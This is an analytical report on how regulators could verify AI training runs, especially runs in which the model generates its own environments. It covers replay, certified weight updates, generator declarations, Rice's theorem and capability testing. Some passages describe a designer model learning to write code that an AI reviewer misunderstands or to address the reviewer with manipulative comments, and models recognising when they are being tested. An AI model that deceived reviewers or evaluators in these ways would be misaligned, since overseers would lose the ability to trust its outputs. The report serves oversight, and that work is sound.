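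Other researchers had already forged records that passed earlier checks of this kind. Choi and colleagues report that their methods address every type of forgery published by then, but they call the methods an opening proposal and invite others to look for weaknesses. They also acknowledge that the checks can miss small amounts of undeclared data. That limit matters here because TRACE taught a model customer-service skills with only four environments.

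### Data that does not exist before training

Choi and colleagues' method does not cover reinforcement learning, because the developer doesn't have the data in advance. In ordinary training on text, the developer must choose the data before the seed fixes its order, so the developer can't know what the weights will be when the model reaches a particular item and can't tailor the item to those weights. This makes it very hard to construct a false dataset that appears to lead to the same final model. In SPADE, the model uses its current weights to generate the next environments and then play them, so the data always depends on the weights.

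Baker and colleagues point out the same problem. Repeating parts of a run shows that the declared data *could* have produced the result, but an inspector also needs evidence that no other data did. Fixing a random data order beforehand is one of the strongest safeguards against undeclared data, but it is incompatible with training in which the model keeps generating data.

Choi and colleagues offer a partial solution for data that arrives in batches by calculating a new seed from each batch. A developer using SPADE could hash each finished set of 24 environments and use the result to fix their order and the seeds of the games. There are about 6 × 10^23 ways to order 24 environments, too many for the developer to try them all. But this only randomises what happens after the model has written the set using its current weights.

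As a remedy, Baker and colleagues tentatively suggest checking that the way the model generated the data would not have helped anyone forge a record. An inspector could check whether the data has the expected statistical properties, have another AI model look for anything suspicious, or ask for the program that generated the data. The inspector could also check that the training code has the usual structure, in which the weights change only according to gradients calculated from the data. Baker and colleagues list reliable tests for deceptive code and data among the unsolved research problems.

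In SPADE, an inspector could also repeat the writing of an environment. They would load the designer's weights from the right point in the run, supply the same instructions, document and seed, and check whether the designer produces the same program. Baker and colleagues also mention making a run's output depend on a value that the inspector supplies. An inspector could send a new random number before each set, and SPADE's software could use it to choose the skills, the documents and the designer's wording. The developer then could not prepare the set in advance or pick a convenient one from many attempts. This would probably restore much of the protection that a fixed order gives.

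### Replaying the environments

In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, Liu (2026) tested a hash chain and exact replay on two simple control tasks. In CartPole, a program balances a pole on a moving cart, and in Acrobot it swings up a jointed arm. Liu trained small neural networks from eight seeds on each task, using three versions of the training. The software recorded every step in the environment and every weight update, with hashes of the weights before and after each update. A separate program then restarted the environments from the recorded seeds, repeated the recorded actions, and compared each new state and reward with the record.

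| | CartPole | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|
| Steps replayed, all with exact matches | 1,122,403 | 1,742,570 |
| Weight updates recorded | 7,200 | 7,200 |
| Size of the recorded steps | 61.3 megabytes | 57.6 megabytes |
| Size after compression | 12.3 megabytes | 12.5 megabytes |

Liu also changed one reward in a copy of a CartPole record, and the checking program rejected the copy at the first step. An earlier version of the system hashed a label that had no effect on the training, so two identical runs could have different hashes. A regulator that required such records would therefore need to specify exactly which fields to hash.

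The same kind of replay should work for SPADE's games, because each is a self-contained program that takes a seed. Each game lasts at most 25 turns, so the 192,000 plays contain at most 4.8 million steps, compared with the 2.9 million that Liu replayed. The inspector would need only the programs and the recorded actions, and could recalculate every reward on ordinary computers without running the language model. Other environments would be harder to replay.

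| System | What the developer would save | What a replay could confirm |
|---|---|---|
| SPADE's games | Program, seed and actions | All observations and rewards |
| Self-play SWE-RL | Container image, the proposer's files and the repair | The test results, unless a test behaves randomly |
| DeepSeek's search tasks | The web pages that the model received | The steps that follow from those pages, but not that the web returned them |
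| Agent World Model | The grading evidence and GPT-5's verdict | The evidence, but not always the verdict, since the judge can change its mind |

A successful replay shows that the recorded actions lead to the recorded results. Liu stresses that this does not prove the recorder was honest, because an accurate record of some other run would also replay successfully. A replay also does not show what the networks learned, so an inspector would still need to test the finished model. Two CartPole networks had similar sets of simple rules describing their behaviour, but they chose the same action in only 51.4% of new situations. Always guessing each network's most common action would have been right 51.3% of the time.

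### Replaying the weight updates

Replaying the environments leaves open whether the model learned from those plays. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, describe a way to certify the weight updates themselves. For each update, their software does the following:

1. It records a hash of the batch of data, and short fingerprints of the weights and optimizer state.
2. It lets the update run, then records new fingerprints.
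3. It uses a hash of the record to decide, with a probability of 1%, whether to check the update. The developer cannot know the answer before committing to the result.
4. If it checks the update, it repeats the calculation from the same starting point and compares the results.
5. It signs the record and adds it to a hash chain.

Liu and Sharma tested the method on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest, the method made training take up to 1.19 times as long and use up to 1.11 times as much memory. Checking 1% of updates almost always detected added, removed or substituted text in the amounts that earlier studies had found were enough to tamper with a model's behaviour. An inspector can also use the certificate to check whether the model trained on a particular piece of text.

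The developer's computers do the repeated calculations, so the inspector needs little computing power but has to trust the checking program that runs there. In the practical version, this trust depends on the developer being unable to alter deliberately obscured software. Liu and Sharma had an AI agent spend eight hours trying to produce a false certificate, and it failed, but they have not carried out a full professional security audit.

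All the training experiments used ordinary language-model training, without reinforcement learning. Liu and Sharma say the method works for any update that depends only on the weights, the optimizer state and the supplied data. A reinforcement-learning update could meet this condition if the data included the recorded plays and their rewards. The certificate would then show that the model learned from those plays, but not that the model had produced them or that the environment had given those rewards. To cover a whole SPADE run, an inspector would have to combine certified updates with replayed games and repeated generation. Neither paper tests this combination.

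The 1% rate might also be too low. If each of SPADE's 400 rollouts led to one update, the software would check about four updates. If ten updates had used undeclared environments, it would have only about a 10% chance of checking at least one of them. Raising that chance to 95% would mean checking about 26% of all updates, which would take considerably more computation. An inspector might do better by choosing which updates to check. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which deals with fine-tuning by outside contractors, uses measurements taken during the run to select the intervals to replay.

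### Why an honest replay may not match

Two runs of the same computation can give different results even if nobody cheats, because computers round numbers and the order of addition affects the rounding. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. Adding 100 and 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But if the chip adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. AI chips split long sums among thousands of parallel calculations, and different types of chip split them differently.

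Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained models on three types of NVIDIA chip with the same data and seed, and the models' weights drifted apart. To prevent this, the researchers calculated with extra precision, rounded after each layer, and recorded which way the first chip rounded numbers close to a rounding boundary. The second chip then rounded those numbers the same way. The final weights matched exactly for a 23-million-parameter image model and a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 model. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

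The rounding records are much larger than the records of environments. For GPT-2, they took up about 20 megabytes per training step of 512 tokens, or 39 kilobytes per token. At that rate, the 1.9 billion tokens in SPADE's plays would need about 75 terabytes. A 30-billion-parameter model would probably need more per token. But Srivastava and colleagues got identical results when they repeated a run on the same type of chip, so a developer might be able to recreate the rounding records later, only for the steps an inspector selected.

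An inspector can tolerate small differences when repeating an update, as Choi and colleagues do. But when an inspector regenerates an environment, a tiny difference in the probabilities can change one word, and the rest of the program may then be completely different. Baker and colleagues identify six obstacles to exact repetition and suggest a fix for each. For example, the developer can record all the random seeds and calculate with integers, whose sums don't depend on the order of addition. The inspector also has to repeat whole batches, because in some models that use only part of their parameters for each token, the other text in the batch affects which part is used. If exact repetition took too much computation, an inspector could run the saved model over the recorded program and check that the model could plausibly have produced each word.

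The inspector also needs suitable hardware. Choi and colleagues suggest that if the developer's chips are rare or too expensive, the inspector could ask the developer to rerun the chosen segment and save more checkpoints. The inspector can then pick a shorter segment and repeat the process until the segment is short enough to check independently.

### Checking that the record is honest

Even a consistent record comes from the developer's own software. Baker and colleagues describe several sources of evidence that would be harder for a developer to control. Security features in the chips could keep their own logs, and separate devices could record the data passing between chips. Each device would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds if it saved everything, so it would have to take random samples. Employees could also compare the declared record with what they remember, although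 a run the size of SPADE might involve only a few people.

Inspectors would also need to look for runs with no record. They could estimate how much computation a data centre performed and compare it with the total for its declared runs. Baker and colleagues have in mind projects that use thousands of chips for months. A run as small as SPADE's would fall within the estimate's margin of error at a large data centre.

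Cryptography can protect a developer's secrets during some checks, but it does not yet replace a record of the training environments. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes zero-knowledge proofs, which let an inspector verify a calculation without seeing the private data behind it. The developer commits to a set of weights before the inspector chooses texts on which to evaluate them. Producing a proof for the main operations takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The proof covers the model's results on those texts but not the training calculations that changed its weights, so it would not show which environments the model was trained in.

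An inspector can also look for omissions by testing the released model. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes a method for inferring, without the developer's logs, whether a particular prompt was used in training. The method compares the released model with the starting model, and requires access to both models' word probabilities and a way to check answers. Prompts that the starting model already handled well are harder to detect because training on them changes the model less. The inspector also needs the prompt, so the method is useful for published or purchased tasks but not for an environment that the model wrote and the developer deleted.

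## What declaring a generator would rule out

An inspector receives records of generated environments only once training is under way. Before then, a developer could file a *generator declaration* describing the program or model that will produce the environments and any limits on its output. The table compares the five main training systems by what is fixed before training, what changes during it, and who writes the grader. It also shows what a generator declaration would contain.

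| System | Fixed before training | Changes during training | Who writes the grader | Contents of a generator declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVE | 400 programs and the rule for raising difficulty | Difficulty levels and individual problems | People | The programs, the rule and the seeds |
| DeepSeek-V3.2's general tasks | 1,827 environments with 4,417 tasks | Only the model's attempts | An AI agent, before training | None needed, since a list is possible |
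| Absolute Zero | Instructions, three problem types and checking code | Every problem, and the model that writes them | People | Starting weights, instructions, checks, memory of earlier problems and reward formula |
| Self-play SWE-RL | Container images, instructions and checks | Every bug, and the model that plants them | People write most of the tests, and the model writes the script and parser | Starting weights, images, instructions, checks, reward formula and tools |
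| SPADE | Instructions, source documents and checks | Every environment, and the model that writes them | The model | All eight items in the next table |

For RLVE, declaring the generator would be almost as informative as giving a complete list, because Zeng and colleagues wrote every program themselves. In Absolute Zero, Self-play SWE-RL and SPADE, a model writes the tasks while its weights change, so a developer could describe the generator only as it was at the start of training.

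### What the declaration would contain

SPADE would need the longest declaration. The table lists what a developer could file before the games run and what an inspector could rule out from each item.

| Item | In SPADE's games run | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The training software, including both reward calculations | Anything except a text-based Python program with reset and step functions |
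| Starting weights | A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters | Very little |
| Prompts | Requests for multi-turn games with hidden information | Nothing for certain, because the model may not follow them |
| Source documents | 15,000 mathematics and science documents | Nothing for certain, though they influence the subjects |
| Memory | Up to 200 earlier environments, with the oldest removed first | Nothing |
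| Validation checks | The program starts and accepts a few actions | Programs that crash immediately |
| Selection rule | Three of six skills at a time, with rewards that favour a 40–60% win rate | Nothing, though very easy and very hard games should become rarer |
| Permitted tools | Text commands to the game, for at most 25 turns | Longer games |

Only the code, the validation checks and the turn limit rule anything out for certain. People wrote all three, and the model cannot change them by writing a different environment.

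The developer would also have to declare the software's settings. In SPADE's tool-use software, one setting selects the instructions for multi-turn tasks, so two developers with identical files could train on different kinds of task. The list of permitted tools should also cover both the proposer and the solver. In Self-play SWE-RL, for example, both have a command line and a file editor.

### What an inspector would gain

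A generator declaration can cover a set of environments that is too large to list, as the code of the one-page sorting program does.

The declaration would also help an inspector check environments after the run. Baker and colleagues suggest that a developer could show where a random sample of its training data came from. For text from a public dataset, the developer would give its position in the dataset, and for synthetic data, the program that generated it. An inspector could choose one of SPADE's saved environments and ask which version of the designer wrote it, with which prompt and document. If the developer could not trace the environment to the declared generator, the inspector would have reason to suspect another source.

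Scher proposes that high-risk organisations register their research plans in advance. One argument for this is that registration helps to prevent accidental violations and leaves a deliberate violator with fewer excuses. The same argument applies to declaring a generator. A developer who had declared single-answer problems and then trained a model on 25-turn games could hardly claim to have misunderstood the rule.

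The declared inputs may also indicate what the model could learn. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* argues that self-play without outside material cannot teach a model anything beyond the environment's rules and what the model already knows. For example, a person with only a Python interpreter could master Python but would not learn what real software projects contain. If this is right, the lists of documents and container images show where new knowledge could enter. That information is more useful for a small model than for a frontier model.

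### Why naming the generator excludes so little

Liu and colleagues point out that a program can express any environment a computer can run, so their designer is not confined to a range of options people chose beforehand. They consider this an advantage over earlier methods. But an inspector who is told only that the environments came from "SPADE's designer" can rule out almost no environments.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the designer cannot write environments more complex than its underlying model can express, and their software caps the designer's output at 16,384 tokens. But a typical 320-line program probably needs only about a quarter of that, which leaves plenty of room for longer tasks.

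The designer also chooses its words partly at random. Unless the software cuts off unlikely words, almost any program that fits within the cap has some chance of appearing, however small. An inspector would therefore learn little by asking whether the designer could write a prohibited environment. Asking how often it does would be more useful, but the answer depends on the designer's weights.

Training changes the designer's weights throughout the run, so the designer writes different environments even when its instructions stay the same. An inspector could have the starting model write 299 environments, which would give a 95% chance of finding any given kind that makes up 1% of its output, but the result would apply only to the starting model.

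A dishonest developer could also tamper with the generator. Baker and colleagues warn that someone could generate synthetic data maliciously, so an inspector might also have to audit the generator and its data. They also describe how someone could plant a message in a public dataset. In SPADE, a few dozen of the 15,000 documents could contain hidden requests for games about breaking into computers, and a hash would confirm only that the documents had not changed. Baker and colleagues suggest accepting only public datasets old enough that planting a message in advance would be impractically slow, but older data might make the training less effective.

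### What Rice's theorem forbids

Because the generator's description excludes so little, an inspector might want a program that reads each environment and decides whether it breaks the rules. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, limits what such a program could do.

Suppose the rule is that an environment may never offer the model a second action, and a model writes this environment (in simplified code):

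```
n = 4
while n is the sum of two primes:
    n = n + 2
offer a second action
```

The program tests 4, 6, 8 and so on, and offers a second action only if it finds an even number that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, so the checker would have to settle the conjecture to decide whether this environment satisfies the rule.

The same trick works with any other calculation in place of the loop, so that the environment offers a second action only if the calculation finishes. A checker that was right about every environment could therefore determine whether any calculation ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. Rice's theorem extends the result to every question about what programs do, except questions that have the same answer for all programs.

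The theorem forbids a general test: one that accepts any program in an ordinary programming language, always finishes, and always gives the right answer about the program's behaviour. This leaves an inspector with several options:

- A checker can answer "don't know" for some programs. The inspector could reject all of these, including the Goldbach game, and the developer would have to replace them with simpler ones.
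- A checker can answer questions about a program's text, such as whether it loads a particular module.
- A checker can determine what a program does within a fixed time on a particular input, simply by running it.

Running programs also has limits. SPADE's car game offers seven actions, so a 25-turn game could have up to 7^25 (about 1.3 × 10^21) action sequences. Rice's theorem does not prevent a computer from trying them all, but doing so would take far too long.

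Zhao and colleagues had a similar problem when they checked that Absolute Zero's programs always give the same output. They ran each program only twice to limit the computation needed. A program that gives one wrong output in 100 runs on average would pass this test about 98% of the time. That may be good enough for filtering training problems, but a program designed to deceive could behave normally until a certain date and pass every earlier test.

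After the run, the inspector has the easier task of finding out what the environments did in the games the model played. Similarly, Baker and colleagues point out that an inspector checking for hidden behaviour in a developer's code only has to show that the behaviour did not occur too often on the inputs the developer used, rather than prove that it could never occur. Replaying the recorded games could show this for SPADE, but only after the model had learned from them.

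### Restricting the language

A regulator could require models to write environments in a language that is easier to analyse than Python. Suppose each game had to be a table that gives the result and reward for each command in every situation. With 50 situations and seven commands, the table would have 350 entries. A short program could trace every route through it and find the fewest actions needed to win. If SPADE's designer had written the car game this way, the program would have found that the player could win on the first turn.

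Programmers already accept some restrictions of this kind. Many languages reject a program that might treat text as a number, even if it would have run correctly.

Formal verification would give a stricter guarantee, since it uses mathematical proof to establish how code behaves, but Baker and colleagues expect that it could severely restrict how developers write code and slow down their engineering. For training code, they suggest a looser structure. The developer divides the code into functions with fixed jobs, such as calculating the model's error or updating its weights, and the inspector's software connects the functions and keeps each one isolated. The update function might have to be under, for example, 10,000 characters.

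Environments could have a similar structure, in which people write the part that counts turns, offers actions and records rewards, and the model supplies the story and the rules. This would probably reduce the variety of environments, and Liu and colleagues do not test how much of SPADE's improvement depends on the freedom to write any program. A restricted language would also not make the training less agentic. The table of 350 entries could describe a game that takes 40 actions to win, though the inspector would at least know how many actions it takes.

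### Checking each environment before use

An inspector could also let models write ordinary Python and require a check before the solver plays each environment. SPADE already runs every program briefly at this stage, so the developer could add further checks.

Some of these checks would be simple. SPADE's instructions for games allow only Python's standard library, but that library includes modules for using the internet. The inspector could therefore require a short list of permitted modules, and the software could reject any program that loads any other module.

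For harder questions, Scher suggests having an AI review all production and research code at high-risk organisations. The AI could report only what is relevant to compliance, so human inspectors would not see the developer's secrets. The amount of code to review would not be a serious obstacle in SPADE, since the programs probably make up less than 1% of the tokens in the games that are run.

Scher is more concerned about reliability. Outside inspectors have to confirm that the right review happens every time it should. The reviewing model also has to be good at reviewing, resist manipulation, and not sabotage the review.

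To ensure no environment skips the review, the reviewer could sign the hash of each approved program, and the training software could refuse to run unsigned ones. The inspector would still have to check that the training software enforces this rule.

Manipulation may be harder to prevent, because a program can include comments or game text addressed to the reviewer. A developer might penalise the designer for each rejected environment, hoping to teach it the rules. The designer could learn to follow them, but could also learn to write code that the reviewer misunderstands. Using a reviewer that the developer has never seen would reduce this risk, but the designer could still learn from which programs passed review.

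There is some evidence that model reviewers make mistakes. SPADE's faulty support-ticket task apparently passed review by a language model that was checking for that kind of fault.

Even an accurate reviewer might miss enough environments to matter. If 10% of 2,400 environments broke a rule and the reviewer caught 95% of those, twelve would get through. That could be enough to affect a model, since TRACE taught one customer-service skills with only four environments. Baker and colleagues suggest saving programs so that inspectors can examine them again once better methods exist. A developer who knew that a violation could be found later might be less willing to risk one, even if current checks were unreliable.

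### Limits that apply to every environment

An inspector does not need to predict what an environment will do if the developer can prevent it from doing anything prohibited. On a computer with no network connection, no environment can reach the internet, whatever its code contains. If the training software ends every game after 25 turns, as SPADE's does, no game can last longer. The inspector would only have to examine the computer and the software around the environments. People control both, so Rice's theorem would not prevent the inspection.

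The declaration should state which limits the software enforces. SPADE's instructions for tool use forbid real network connections and outside programs, but the validation checks Liu and colleagues describe test whether the environment runs and whether its tasks are possible. A developer who quoted only the instructions would be declaring what it had asked the model to do, without showing that the software enforces those limits.

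A limit on turns does not necessarily limit actions, because a model with a command line can write a script that runs hundreds of commands in one turn. A limit on the length of an attempt would also fail if the model could save its work and continue in the next attempt. The declaration would therefore also need to limit commands and running time, and require each attempt to start afresh. Self-play SWE-RL already takes a similar precaution by deleting a code repository's history before the solver starts, because the history could reveal the original code.

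If Absolute Zero's developer declared that every attempt ends after one written response and that the model has no tools, that limit would exclude agentic training whatever the proposer wrote. Zhao and colleagues chose programming problems partly because programming languages can express any computation, so the proposer has almost as much freedom as SPADE's designer. It might simulate a shop for 100 days and ask for daily decisions that would make a profit. The solver would have to write all 100 decisions at once, without seeing what happened on the first day. This might teach it to plan, but it could not act, observe the result and change course.

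A limit on network access would not do the same for SPADE's tool-use training. Even if the developer declared "simulated tools only, with no network access or outside programs" and the software enforced this perfectly, the designer's instructions would still call for three to five customer requests with four to eight tool calls allowed for each, or 12 to 40 in total. In one type of task, the customer leaves out a fact such as an order number, and the model has to find it before it can act. This agentic training made the model better at using tools over several steps. The limit would protect real systems during training, but it would not stop the model from learning to act on its own.

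Liu and colleagues saw a similar change in the games run, which was also entirely simulated. At first, the solver tried to work out the whole answer in advance and could not recover when the game rejected it. By step 200 it was testing short hypotheses, and by step 300 it was gathering evidence before drawing a conclusion.

To exclude this kind of training, a declaration would have to limit the length of each attempt. The term "single-turn" would be ambiguous, because SPADE's instructions for "single-turn" games by default let the player try the same puzzle up to ten times, with feedback after each wrong answer. "One response per attempt" would be clearer, as long as the training software enforced it.

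A rule that allowed some tool use would need a higher limit, and nobody has established how many steps make a system an agent rather than a tool. Baker and colleagues caution that verifying a technical rule does not show that the rule achieves its purpose. For example, an inspector might be able to prove that no attempt lasted more than ten steps without being able to prove that a ten-step limit was safe.

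### Testing the finished model

An inspector could test what the finished model can do instead of examining how the developer trained it. This could detect agentic abilities from any source, including environments that the developer had deleted and recordings of another model's attempts. Scher considers such tests useful when inspectors can see little of a developer's work. But inspectors need access to the model to run them, so the tests cannot find a model that a developer keeps secret.

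SPADE's scores on ACEBench-Agent, the test of multi-step tool use, show how difficult it would be to choose a pass mark.

| Qwen3 model | Score before SPADE | Score after SPADE |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 48.4 | 57.3 |
| 8B | 60.0 | 69.0 |
| 30B | 62.0 | 75.9 |

If a regulator banned models that scored above 65, the ban would cover the trained 8B and 30B models but not the 4B model, which had the same kind of training. A limit low enough to ban the trained 4B model would also ban the larger models as they were before SPADE. Alibaba may already have given those models agentic training, but the scores alone are not enough to tell.

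The inspector could instead look for an unexpected rise in the score, but would need to know what rise to expect. Scher notes that researchers still have little basis for predicting how the inputs to training will affect a model's abilities. For example, Absolute Zero raised the 7B coding model's mathematics score by 15.2 points with programming problems alone, while Zhao and colleagues found that other methods of training models on code raised these scores by an average of only 0.65 points. An inspector who relied on that average would have suspected undeclared mathematics data in the Absolute Zero run.

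A low score would not clear a developer either. Scher warns that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and current tests do not reliably allow for this. A tester can also fine-tune a model to bring out hidden abilities, but no method can yet establish the limit of a model's abilities. Scher therefore concludes that test results can only show that inspectors should investigate further. After a suspicious score, inspectors could ask for the saved environments and check whether the training software had enforced the declared limits.
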